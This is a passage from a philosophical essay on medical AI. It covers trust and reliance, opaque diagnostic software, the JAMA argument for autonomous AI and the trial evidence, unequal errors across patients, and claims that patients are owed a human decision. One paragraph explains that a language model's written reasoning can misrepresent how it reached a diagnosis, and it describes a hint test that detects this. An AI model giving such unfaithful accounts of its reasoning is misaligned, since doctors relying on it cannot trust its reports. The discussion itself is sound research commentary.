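If Mainz's second objection is even partly right, the argument over who or what can be trusted may be a distraction. Ferrario (2025) goes some way towards this conclusion in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob and his colleagues are equally good at relying on it *appropriately*, meaning that they accept its correct results and use their own judgement when it is wrong. But Bob also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and has had an engineer build him a special interface, because "you can never be too sure". Ferrario says that the colleagues trust the system more than Bob does. On his account, trust is a measure of how efficiently someone relies on a thing, and researchers should study reliance first.

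Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021), in *Before and beyond trust*, are more worried about the word "trust". They argue that efforts to win public trust in medical AI divert attention from whatever would justify that trust, and can leave people who trust it vulnerable. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, describes a drawback of restricting the word to agents. If only agents can be trusted, it presumably makes no sense to distrust a machine either, and people lose a natural way to express reasonable suspicion.

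Whether to call it "trust" or "reliance" matters very little when a hospital is deciding whether to use the software. Two people who agree about how often the system errs, who checks it and who answers to the family when it fails have no practical disagreement, even if they use different words. The choice of word matters more when the hospital talks to patients. A patient who is told he can trust the scan reader may think that someone has accepted a duty to look carefully at his scan, but no one has accepted that duty when the software reads scans autonomously.

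### Believing a result that no one can explain

All these accounts need some way to establish that a system is reliable when nobody can follow how it works. Even the designers of software that learns from thousands of labelled scans usually cannot trace the steps from an image to a result. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that doctors can still be justified in believing such results. Under their position, *computational reliabilism*, a belief in a result is justified if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their imagined example of a system that calculates chemotherapy doses, staff who know that the system is reliable are justified in believing that a particular dose is right, even though none of them could reconstruct the calculation.

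Knowing that a process is reliable takes evidence, and they take over four kinds from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how the model simplifies things;
- the history of successful and failed uses of such systems;
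- the judgement of experts.

Durán and Jongsma give most attention to the experts, partly because a system's reliability can vary from one hospital to another. Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

They also argue against those who want to open the black box. Suppose a second program highlights the part of the scan that supposedly led to the first program's result. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the highlighting is accurate, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. Using a third program to check the second would raise the same problem. Eventually she has to rely on evidence that a program works, and she could have had that evidence for the first one.

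The argument shows that an explanation cannot replace testing. Explanations may still be useful, since a second program may be simpler than the first and easier to test. The argument also does not affect models simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, such as a short decision tree. Ferrario and Loi notice that Durán and Jongsma call transparency "not always necessary" in one place and "necessary, although not sufficient" in another, and think that the first statement fits the theory better.

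A more serious difficulty is that trust based on reliability still depends on responsible people. Somebody has to run the validation, report the failures as well as the successes, and give an honest expert opinion. The man in the emergency department could not examine any of that evidence. If he was justified in relying on the software, it was because he was justified in relying on the people who had tested it, and those people did have obligations and could be blamed for neglecting them. At best, then, computational reliabilism shows that the responsible party need not be the person or system that reads the scan.

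### Aspirin and the demand for reasons

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that modern clinicians prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. Electroconvulsive therapy for severe depression and lithium for mood disorders are similar cases. If a good record was enough for aspirin, an accurate diagnostic system arguably should not have to meet a higher standard. London also doubts that medical expertise was ever as orderly and explainable as critics of AI assume.

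The comparison with aspirin is good but incomplete in two ways. Aspirin is the same drug in every hospital, whereas software may work well on one hospital's scanners and patients and worse on another's. A doctor who prescribes a painkiller can also usually see whether it has helped, but when software misses a bleed, the patient goes home, and the hospital may not find out until he comes back or dies. The aspirin case therefore supports using tools we cannot explain if the evidence that they work is about as good as the evidence for an established drug, which is not true of most AI devices.

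Critics of opaque systems also object that a doctor who cannot see the reasons for a recommendation cannot find the mistake in them, even if she disagrees with the conclusion. Many clinicians seem to share this concern. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a study of acute care, 79% of respondents agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, while only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. An emergency physician told the researchers that even a black box "needs to at least make logical sense". The survey shows what would make clinicians trust AI more, but this may differ from what would make AI trustworthy.

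*Three observations about justifying AI* (Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, 2022) discusses a case in which seeing a model's reasons would have made a difference. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk, and so favoured less aggressive treatment for them. Asthmatics in the data had done better, but only because doctors had treated them more aggressively. Any doctor who learned that the model was counting asthma in a patient's favour would have suspected a mistake. Further testing on old records might not have revealed it, because the asthmatics in those records did survive more often. This is a problem for a theory that bases trust on a record of correct results, since the prediction was accurate but acting on it could have killed people. The problem is less serious for a head scan, because whether a patient has a bleed doesn't depend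 on what the doctors do next.

Muralidharan and colleagues propose *justifying AI*, in which an opaque core system makes the decision and a second system produces a medical justification for it without revealing how the core works. They model this on software that identifies birds. When the core labels a picture as a western grebe, the second system lists the long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eyes, which distinguish the bird from a Laysan albatross. A doctor could use a similar justification to check a diagnosis. If the justification made no sense, she would have reason to think the core had made an error.

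They concede that medical knowledge has gaps, so the core will sometimes be right when no good justification exists, and a doctor who always overrides it in such cases will do worse on average. They are prepared to accept some of that loss, partly because they think reliability without understanding may be fragile. A system can do well in present circumstances and fail in unexpected ones, while a doctor who understands a condition can adapt. They also consider letting the patient choose between the doctor's explicable recommendation and the algorithm's more reliable one. That might suit some decisions, but an unconscious patient cannot choose, and patients are badly placed to judge a new technology.

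The proposal works only if wrong decisions tend to receive bad justifications. A second system that could write a persuasive case for anything would be worse than none. HealthExec describes a paper in which Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues make a related distinction between interpretable and explainable systems. An *interpretable* system uses a function that people can follow. An *explainable* one keeps its opaque function and adds a simpler one that approximates the results, so the function that explains a decision is not the one that produced it. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even such approximations can help doctors understand a system's behaviour, make fewer mistakes with it and justify their decisions.

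Language models make the problem more pressing because they can write pages of plausible reasoning alongside a diagnosis. The text reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, but the model may have reached it another way, and a doctor cannot tell by reading. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint to a question. If the answer changes to match the hint and the written reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer. A doctor can still check each step of the reasoning against the patient, as she would with a colleague's argument. But she should not treat the text as evidence of how the model reached the diagnosis unless someone has tested that model and found that its written reasoning matches its internal process.

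### The scan that no one can explain

If the hospital's software is as reliable as the invented figures suggest, what has this man lost because nobody can explain why it cleared his scan?

The man has lost some information about his own risk. The chance of a bleed after a clear result, 1 in 883, is an average over everyone the software clears. Suppose that 500 of the 8,830 cleared scans had scores just under the cut-off, and that eight of the ten missed bleeds were among them. A patient in that group would have about a 1 in 63 chance of a bleed, not much lower than the 1 in 50 chance before the result. For the other cleared patients, the chance would be about 1 in 4,165. If the man was one of the 500, his doctor learned almost nothing from the "no bleed" result and did not realize it. The hospital could fix this by reporting the score along with the error rates for different scores, which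 would not require anyone to understand how the software works.

He has also lost a chance to have someone question the reading. An emergency doctor uneasy about the headache could call a radiologist and ask whether she had looked at a particular spot. The doctor can't have that conversation with a program that returns only a yes or a no, but could still ask a radiologist to read the scan. This loss matters most to patients whose doctors already suspect a mistake, and the man's doctor did not.

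His widow also will not get an explanation, but it is easy to exaggerate this loss, because a radiologist who missed the same bleed might have little to tell her beyond "I looked and I didn't see it". Durán and Jongsma cite an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that people wrongly assume human decisions are open to inspection and then hold machines to a higher standard. That seems fair for perceptual tasks such as reading a scan, but less so for decisions such as refusing someone chemotherapy. A doctor who refuses treatment can normally give reasons that the patient could dispute, and Muralidharan and colleagues think it unsatisfactory to tell a patient only that the algorithm is rarely wrong.

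So the man loses less than critics of black boxes tend to suggest, and the hospital could restore most of what he loses with better reporting and a radiologist on call. The case for using opaque systems is weakest where no radiologist is available. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the arguments on both sides, similarly finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks explanations.

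### Questions a good record cannot settle

Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief is enough to justify an action. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once as a precaution. Others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept that the algorithm is reliable and still disagree about what to do. Similarly, a system that ranks treatments by how long patients survive uses a different standard from a patient who mainly wants to avoid suffering. Durán and Jongsma therefore want doctors to discuss the options with patients and not to follow recommendations blindly. In a commentary on their paper, *Concerning a seemingly intractable feature of the accountability gap*, Lang (2021) agrees that blind deference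 would be irresponsible even though the gains in accuracy are real.

Choosing the cut-off also involves a value judgement, although reading a scan seems more factual. Lowering the cut-off might catch six of the ten missed bleeds but cause a thousand more false alarms, each of which takes up a radiologist's time and delays someone else's scan. Testing cannot show whether that is a good exchange. A single overall figure also cannot show whether the remaining errors fall mostly on one group of patients, or whether that would be acceptable.

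The record also doesn't establish who owes redress when the software is wrong. Even software that everyone agreed was good enough to use would miss some bleeds. Durán and Jongsma think doctors can be accountable for using a system they do not fully understand, as they already are with MRI scanners. That may be sensible, but the software's error rate is no reason to choose it over making the hospital or the developer compensate the family.

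## The argument that the more accurate decision-maker should decide

Some people think that medical scans should be read by whoever is more accurate, human or AI, because it is better for a hospital to prevent a death than to compensate the family for it. They can agree that it is bad when a decision-maker cannot answer for a decision, but they think an avoidable death is worse.

The argument's factual premise is that AI working alone gets, or will soon get, better results on some medical tasks than doctors do, including doctors who use AI. Its moral premise is that better results are reason enough to hand the decision to AI. Nearly all the published dispute is about the factual premise.

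### The JAMA Viewpoint

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the main statement of this view, an opinion essay called *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Its authors are Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They hold that large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, already surpass doctors at five tasks, which Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists:

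- gathering information from patients;
- making diagnoses;
- choosing tests to pin down a diagnosis without overspending;
- recommending treatments;
- managing chronic diseases, at least diabetes, osteoarthritis, high cholesterol and breast cancer.

They predict that by 2030 AI will probably be ready to do such work alone in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows. They leave out surgery, childbirth and other physical procedures, which robots cannot yet perform alone. Reading a head scan is part of diagnosis, but their argument is about language models that talk to patients and reason about written records, so it applies to the brain-scan case only by analogy.

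Two of the four, Vinod Khosla and his son Neal, have a financial interest in the conclusion. Vinod, a venture capitalist, has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online primary care company that Neal runs. Emanuel is a bioethicist and oncologist at the University of Pennsylvania, where Baker-Butler is a research fellow. The oncologist Vinay Prasad, who finds the central claim entirely possible, answers critics of these interests by saying that most essays in JAMA come from people who profit from what they recommend. His reply is more a complaint about JAMA than a defence of the essay, and the interests are a good reason to check the essay's evidence. Curai is more cautious than the essay. It treats patients with AI but keeps a team of doctors for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*.

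### How a doctor's review could make results worse

Emanuel and his co-authors deny that a doctor with AI will outperform both a doctor alone and AI alone, though many people who accept that AI can outperform a doctor would still expect this. In Southwick's interview *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel says that doctors who correct a system that is right 99.9% of the time "can also introduce errors", and that their corrections become more likely to be mistakes as the system improves.

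Suppose the software gets a share *a* of cases right, and a doctor who reviews every result corrects a share *c* of its mistakes and wrongly changes a share *s* of its correct results. Together they are right in *a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c* of cases, which is better than the software alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*. If the doctor corrects half of the software's mistakes and the software is right 90% of the time, her review improves accuracy only if she wrongly changes fewer than 1 in 18 of its correct results. If the software is right 99.9% of the time, the limit is about 1 in 2,000. A doctor whose skill stays the same can therefore improve accuracy at first but reduce it once the software gets good enough.

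As evidence that this happens, Emanuel and his co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on humans working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. Pairing the two improved results where humans had been better on their own and worsened them where AI had been better. One possible reason is *algorithm aversion*, a tendency to override a program's advice even after hearing that the program is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies of algorithm aversion find it, and it is strongest in highly trained experts. The same doctor may also show the opposite failing, automation bias, at other times. Emanuel and his co-authors also mention chess, where a computer beat the world champion in 1997 and, by 2017, computers alone were beating the best teams of human and computer.

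Their other main source is a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone. This would show that the doctor causes harm only if the teams had done worse than AI alone. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* adds that doctors with AI scored seven percentage points higher than doctors without it, and that fewer than half of the teams beat both the doctor and the AI working separately. If the team and the software perform about equally well, a hospital can keep the doctor for other reasons without causing more deaths.

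The algebra also has a weakness, because it counts every mistake as equally bad. In the brain-scan case, the software clears 8,830 scans, 8,820 of them correctly, which matches Emanuel's 99.9%. Suppose a radiologist rereads them all. She finds six of the ten missed bleeds but wrongly flags 88 (1%) of the healthy patients. The share of correct results falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, so by that measure she has made things worse. But six people with bleeding in their skulls stay in hospital, while 88 others have an unnecessary night there or another scan. Most people would call that an improvement, if the hospital can spare the radiologist. A finding that doctors lower a system's "performance" therefore doesn't show that more patients are harmed, unless the researchers weighted the mistakes by the harm they cause.

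### Doormen and the rest of a doctor's job

Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, replied to the essay in a post called *On Straw Men and Doormen*. He accepts much of the essay but disagrees about what follows from it. He thinks that AI will often beat doctors at diagnosis and management when given a well-organised set of facts, and that doctors who step in will sometimes do harm. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), he adds that AI will eventually also learn to pick out what matters in a messy real case, which until recently many doctors thought only people could do.

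Wachter describes what he calls the doorman fallacy, in which someone thinks that a doorman's job is just to open the door and so expects automatic doors to replace him. But doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints, and expensive buildings still employ them. Wachter thinks that doctors also do much besides choosing diagnoses and treatments, such as telling a patient that he is dying or helping him find the option that suits him. He expects patients to go on valuing this.

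Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer in the same post that keeping doormen does not kill anyone. They cite an estimate that doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year, and say that 15% to 35% of older people living at home are prescribed drugs that geriatric specialists consider unsuitable for them. They compare a doctor who supervises AI to a driver in a car with automatic safety features, and say that such cars would still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars.

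The kind of evidence that exists for driving would settle the matter. Researchers can compare Waymo's cars with other cars because both drive on real roads and there are records of their crashes. Nobody has comparable figures for AI that treats patients by itself, and Emanuel concedes in Southwick's interview that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose.

Wachter's analogy gives hospitals a reason to keep employing doctors, but not to let them overrule the software. A hospital could leave the diagnosis to AI and have a doctor explain it, comfort the patient and talk through the options. Prasad doubts that the comforting even requires an oncologist, since a nurse might be better at it. To defend doctors' authority over the diagnosis, Wachter would have to show that they need it to do the rest of their job, perhaps because they cannot help a patient choose a treatment without judging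 whether the diagnosis is right for that patient. That seems true of choosing how to treat prostate cancer, but much less true of looking for blood on a scan.

In June 2026, members of the American Medical Association adopted policies under which AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Its chief executive, John Whyte, gave two replies to the essay in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He asked whether anyone with chest pain really wants a language model to treat them in an emergency department, and he denied that "simply performing a diagnostic test" is the practice of medicine. Many patients surely do prefer a doctor, but their preference is not evidence about who makes fewer mistakes, and some would change their minds if the difference were large.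 Whether reading a scan counts as practising medicine also matters little, because a patient can die from how a scan is read, as the man with the headache did.

Whyte's criticism of the evidence is stronger. TecnoAndroid reports his objections that several of the studies were simulations, that in some the judges knew whose answers they were judging, and that not all of the studies support the thesis. Emanuel replies that ChatGPT is less than four years old and that he is predicting the next four. This is a reasonable reply about the models' skill, since most of the published studies tested models that their makers have since replaced with much better ones, and so probably understate what AI can now do. But better models don't resolve the objection that some of the evidence comes from acted consultations rather than real ones.

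### Written cases and actors

Most studies comparing AI with doctors use written cases. Emanuel and his co-authors cite one in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 specialists in internal medicine did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they saw. The 75 cases the doctors didn't see are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. In another study, a Microsoft system worked through 56 difficult cases with an $8,000 budget for tests. It reached the right diagnosis about four times as often as doctors did, at 19.1% lower cost per case. However, the doctors couldn't consult colleagues, textbooks or the internet, as they normally could in a hospital. A more recent system, MIRA, correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases in simulated health records, compared with 78.1% for doctors (Hindustan Times).

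The April 2026 *Science* study of the o1 model, which Parsons cites, came closer to ordinary practice because it used staff notes on actual emergency patients in Boston. Using the kind of notes a nurse might take on arrival, the model found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of 76 patients. Two senior doctors using the same notes did so for 55% and 50%, as Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* reports. The model therefore succeeded with about nine more patients than the better doctor. Adam Rodman, a co-author who later defended the doctor's role with Parsons, told Narang (2026) that the result validates the models' diagnostic ability on real clinical data but does not mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". Arjun Manrai, the senior co-author, points out that the model received only text, whereas a doctor also listens to the patient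 and observes the patient's behavior (Pain News Network's *Can AI Outperform Human Doctors?*).

A reader who replied to Prasad's post argues that in nearly every study where AI outperforms doctors, a human expert has already collected the facts, checked them and removed what was irrelevant. If that is right, it also explains why doctors add so little in these experiments, since the case they receive contains nothing for them to correct. In a clinic, the record may be wrong and the patient may have forgotten something important. The reader overstates the point by treating it as a permanent limit on AI, but describes well what tests on written cases leave out.

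Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) has to collect the facts itself by asking questions. In its best-known test, a randomised, double-blind study, actors presented 159 cases by text chat to AMIE and to 20 primary care doctors. Expert doctors who judged the conversations rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint in 97% of cases and the doctors in 50%. For asking about other symptoms the figures were 88% and 35%, for past illnesses 85% and 50%, and for current medicines 68% and 45%. The differences are large, but the text format suited AMIE, because doctors are used to talking to patients, hearing how breathless they are and examining them. A busy doctor also types fewer questions than a program, for which typing takes no effort.

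An Oxford study seems to support the opposite conclusion. Bean and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) gave 1,298 members of the British public written scenarios and asked what might be wrong and how urgently to seek help. When given the scenarios directly, chatbots named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same chatbots named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than people who used any method they liked. Wachter takes this to show that patients don't know which details matter and need a doctor to ask about them.

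Emanuel and Baker-Butler call it "just a bad study" because the participants were not ill. They read about someone else's illness and described it to a chatbot, leaving out details. In one exchange, the scenario described the worst headache of a person's life, but the participant told the chatbot about a "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler say that someone with such a headache would have told the chatbot it was the worst of their life.

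They have a point. The "worst headache of my life" is a classic warning sign of bleeding in the skull, which the man in the emergency department might have had. But the actors in the AMIE study were also describing illnesses they didn't have. If that disqualifies Bean and colleagues' Oxford study, it should at least lower confidence in the AMIE study, where trained actors may have described symptoms more clearly than a frightened patient would. The two studies' results are also compatible. The Oxford participants mostly had to decide for themselves what to tell a general-purpose chatbot, while AMIE is built to ask the questions a doctor would. AI that takes a proper history may do well with patients who would get poor advice from a chatbot that relies on them to volunteer information.

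### Real patients

The evidence Emanuel and Baker-Butler consider most impressive is a study by Zeltzer and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The researchers looked back at 461 real visits to an online urgent care clinic, where software questioned the patient in a structured chat and recommended a treatment before a doctor took over. Expert reviewers rated the software's recommendations as optimal in 77% of visits and the doctors' final decisions as optimal in 67%. Because the doctors had access to the software's advice, the study compares AI alone with a doctor who has AI, the comparison on which the JAMA essay's argument depends.

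The study is less decisive than they suggest. The researchers could not tell whether doctors had looked at the software's advice, so some of those counted as working with AI may not have seen it. The reviewers knew which recommendations came from the software. The sample included only visits for a few common complaints, and only those where the software was confident enough to make a recommendation. Nobody followed the patients to see whether those who received the better-rated treatment recovered sooner. The study is fair evidence that software can handle urinary infections and sore throats as well as doctors who are hurrying through online visits, but it provides little evidence about patients whose cases are difficult for software.

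AMIE has now been tested with real patients too. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients of a Boston clinic chat with it up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and never had to stop one. Eight weeks later the researchers read the patients' records to find the final diagnosis, which had been on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its first three suggestions in 75%. Evaluators who did not know whose work they were reading rated AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and the safety of its plans about the same as those of the clinic's staff, but found the staff's plans more practical and less wasteful.

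The staff had received AMIE's transcript, including its suggested diagnoses, before the appointment. So this study, like Zeltzer and colleagues', compares AI alone with doctors who had AI's help, and this time the doctors were equal or better. They also had the advantage of seeing the patient. A study of 100 patients could easily miss a moderate difference, so this one cannot show that AI alone and doctors with its help are equally good. The cases were also relatively easy, because staff had already judged that no patient needed emergency care, each patient had a single complaint, and the study excluded pregnant women and anyone seeking help for their mental health.

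In one small randomised trial, an AI adjusted the insulin doses of people with type 2 diabetes by talking to them. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for patients whose doctors made the adjustments (Medical Economics). Adjusting insulin mostly means following a rule every day, which doctors have no time to do, so the software's advantage may have been its availability more than its judgement. The FDA has since cleared a product called UpDoc for the same job. A clinician sets the target and the limits, and the software tells the patient how much insulin to inject within them.

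The large randomised trials have tested whether AI helps doctors. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues (*The Lancet*, January 2026) reported on about 106,000 women who came for breast screening. For half of them, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. For the others, software scored each mammogram first, and usually only one radiologist read those with low scores. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings, which include those that screening missed, were 12% less common with AI, though that could be chance. Interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. The trial is good evidence that software can safely take over part of a radiologist's work. It cannot show whether the remaining radiologist made screening more or less accurate, because no group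 of women had their mammograms read by software alone.

The other large trial took place in Kenya, at clinics run by the company Penda Health, where a language model checks the notes of clinical officers, who do much of a primary care doctor's work after shorter training. In an earlier study of 39,849 visits by Penda and OpenAI, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Mateen et al., 2026), tested whether patients did better. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without the model and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of cases with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference well within chance (ReachMD).

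In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji treats this as a warning to readers of the JAMA essay. People who work on improving hospitals have long distinguished the process of care, such as whether a doctor followed the guideline, from its outcome. They have repeatedly found improvements in process that did not help patients. In Kenya, the model improved the records and treatment plans but not the patients' health. Most of the studies in which AI beats doctors measure process.

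However, the trial does not show that better decisions are useless. Most primary care patients recover whatever care they receive. Treatment failed in about 2% of cases, so each group had only around a hundred failures, and a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit or harm. The trial team also cautions that the results may not apply to richer countries, where care is already better (University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*). And the clinicians could ignore the model, so the trial did not test how patients would have fared if the model had made the decisions.

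### The missing trial

Sorting the studies by what they compared and what they measured shows how little of the evidence bears on the essay's main claim.

| Study | Cases | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* study of o1 | 76 sets of emergency notes | AI alone, doctor alone | Correct diagnosis |
| MIRA | 311 simulated records | AI alone, doctor alone | Correct diagnosis |
| AMIE with actors | 159 acted consultations | AI alone, doctor alone | Experts' ratings |
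| Bean and colleagues | Written scenarios | Public with AI, public without | Correct condition and urgency |
| Zeltzer and colleagues | 461 real visits | AI alone, doctor with access to AI | Experts' ratings |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 100 real patients | AI alone, doctor with AI's notes | Final diagnosis, experts' ratings |
| Gommers and colleagues | About 106,000 women | Radiologists with AI, two radiologists | Cancers found and missed |
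| Mateen and colleagues | 9,691 real patients | Clinicians with AI, clinicians without | Treatment failure |

Emanuel and his co-authors' argument holds only if AI alone does better than doctors with AI, for real patients and in outcomes that matter to those patients. Two of the studies make that comparison with real patients, but their results conflict, and neither measured whether patients did better. The American Medical Association's position requires that doctors with AI do at least as well as AI alone. Trials showing that AI helps doctors, which defenders of the doctor's role often cite, do not establish this, because AI alone might have done better still. Someone who thinks that only a responsible person may decide does not need either result, but should want to know how many lives are lost by following that principle.

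A trial that could settle the factual question would randomly assign patients to a doctor alone, a doctor with AI, or AI alone with a way to summon help in an emergency. It would count deaths, missed diseases and harm from unnecessary treatment over several months. It would have to be large. Suppose one way of reading head scans misses 10% of bleeds and another misses 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 435 patients with bleeds in each group. If 1 scan in 50 shows a bleed, they would need nearly 22,000 scans per group, or about 65,000 in total. A trial of this size is feasible, since the Swedish trial was larger.

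Getting permission is the harder problem. Emanuel told Southwick that too few studies have taken place in real clinics because nobody has worked out who would approve autonomous AI, who would be liable for its mistakes or who would pay for it. Similarly, epocrates notes that current regulation and liability rules assume a supervising human. Hospitals are therefore waiting for evidence, but the rules make it hard to collect. In a later essay, *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, Vinod Khosla and a co-author call for experiments with AI in control. One can support such experiments without expecting AI to outperform humans, and the simplest tasks, like adjusting insulin within set limits, are an obvious place to begin.

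If the more accurate reader should decide, that may currently mean the radiologist for head scans. In the emergency setting described earlier, radiologists still in training caught more bleeds than the software did. Anyone who accepts the principle would have to let the trainees decide there, and let software decide if it becomes more accurate than they are.

### When the errors fall on different patients

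Suppose a trial does show that the software is better. In the invented hospital, it misses 10 of the 200 bleeds, and a radiologist reading alone would miss 20. If the radiologist would also have missed the software's 10, switching to the software saves 10 people and leaves no one worse off. But software and people tend to find different things difficult. In the extreme case, they miss entirely different bleeds, so the switch saves 20 people but kills 10 others whom a radiologist would have saved. The man with the headache might be one of those 10, and his widow could say that he died so that the hospital could improve its average.

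The best reply is that the choice should be judged by what was known before anyone was scanned. A patient who arrives with a bleed has a 10% chance that the radiologist will miss it and a 5% chance that the software will. Neither he nor the hospital knows which kind of bleed he has. If he cares about surviving, he should want the software, and so should every other patient, including the ten who turn out to be unlucky. Similarly, most of us think it right to offer a vaccine that may kill a few people who would never have caught the disease, provided that it saves many more and nobody could have identified the victims in advance.

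That proviso often fails. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients with bleeds have had brain surgery before, which makes their scans look unusual. The radiologist misses 10% of bleeds in both groups, so 4 among these patients and 16 among the rest. The software misses 8 among these patients and 2 among the rest. The total still falls from 20 to 10, but the software is twice as likely as the radiologist to miss a bleed in a patient who has had brain surgery, and he can know this before his scan. So not everyone should want the software. The better average gives him no reason to accept it, because only other patients benefit.

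The hospital can send the scans of people who have had brain surgery to a radiologist and leave the rest to the software. This reduces the number of missed bleeds to six, fewer than either would miss alone, and leaves no group worse off than if the radiologist read every scan. Unequal errors are therefore a reason not to use the software for everyone, but they don't rule out letting it decide for some patients. If accuracy is what matters, the hospital has to choose who decides separately for each kind of patient.

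The moral premise also depends on the size of the gain. If the software missed ten fewer bleeds a year, it would be hard to tell those ten families that their relatives had died so that somebody could be held responsible for the reading. If it missed one fewer in five years, a hospital might reasonably prefer to keep a person who owed each patient a careful look. Emanuel and his co-authors do not say how large the gain must be, and a trial cannot settle that question.

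A trial also may not reveal which patients the software fails. The difference between the software's eight missed bleeds out of 40 and the radiologist's four could easily be due to chance, so one hospital would need several years of records to be confident that people with surgical scars were at greater risk. It would also need to trace the patients who had gone home with a clear result, including those who died elsewhere.

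## The argument that patients are owed a human decision

Suppose the hospital's software had been right. The man with the headache has no bleed, and he recovers at home after the software clears his scan without a doctor looking at it. Some philosophers think that handing a decision to a machine can wrong someone even when the machine is correct and there would have been someone to sue if it had made a mistake. In their view, people are owed a human being who makes certain decisions about them and takes those decisions seriously.

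### Bearing the moral weight

In *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), Christine Susienka defends this view for people whose roles already give them duties to one another, such as doctors and patients or judges and defendants. She assumes for the sake of argument that AI can be accurate and unbiased, and sets aside responsibility gaps because they mainly concern errors. She then asks what a patient loses when an AI reaches the same conclusion as a human expert.

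Her answer starts from *recognition respect*, an idea she takes from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. People are entitled to this respect simply because they are human moral agents, and showing it means taking them seriously as moral equals. Susienka argues that when a decision could change someone's life, recognition respect requires a person to "bear the moral weight" of it. That person has to adopt the judgement as their own and apply it to this particular patient, knowing how it will affect the patient's life. A doctor who reads out a program's treatment plan without endorsing it has only reported a result.

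Suppose a woman of 84 arrives at the hospital unconscious, with a large bleed. Surgery might save her life but would probably leave her unable to speak or to live at home. Software trained on thousands of similar patients recommends keeping her comfortable rather than operating, and any good surgeon would agree. On Susienka's account, the hospital fails her if the surgeon merely passes this recommendation on to her daughter, even though it is right. If the surgeon instead examines her, asks the daughter what her mother would have wanted and concludes that it would be wrong to operate, a person has taken on the burden of deciding.

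Susienka denies that software could do this. She accepts that some AI systems are agents in a basic sense, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but says they lack self-consciousness, emotions, and the human vulnerability that gives rise to compassion. Even if a machine could bear the weight, it would lack the doctor's relationship with the patient, so it would still be unclear whether the doctor should hand over the decision.

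One of her supporting arguments is weak. She objects that AI judges people by statistics about others, and says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But doctors also use statistics about other people whenever they prescribe a drug because it worked in a trial, and the hospital's software does examine this man's own scan. She would be right to make the more modest claim that someone should ask whether anything about this patient makes the average misleading.

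### The harm to the doctor

Susienka also thinks that outsourcing decisions degrades the people who do it, because they stop exercising their moral capacities and stop feeling responsible for what happens. She develops this point mainly for citizens, drawing on the philosopher John Dewey's view that democracy needs people who feel "effective responsibility" for their society. She argues that judges who must apply a law to the person in front of them keep having to ask whether it is a good law. Something similar is plausible in medicine. A surgeon who has to tell families that she won't operate may come to doubt the guideline she is following, while one who forwards the software's recommendations has less reason to think about it.

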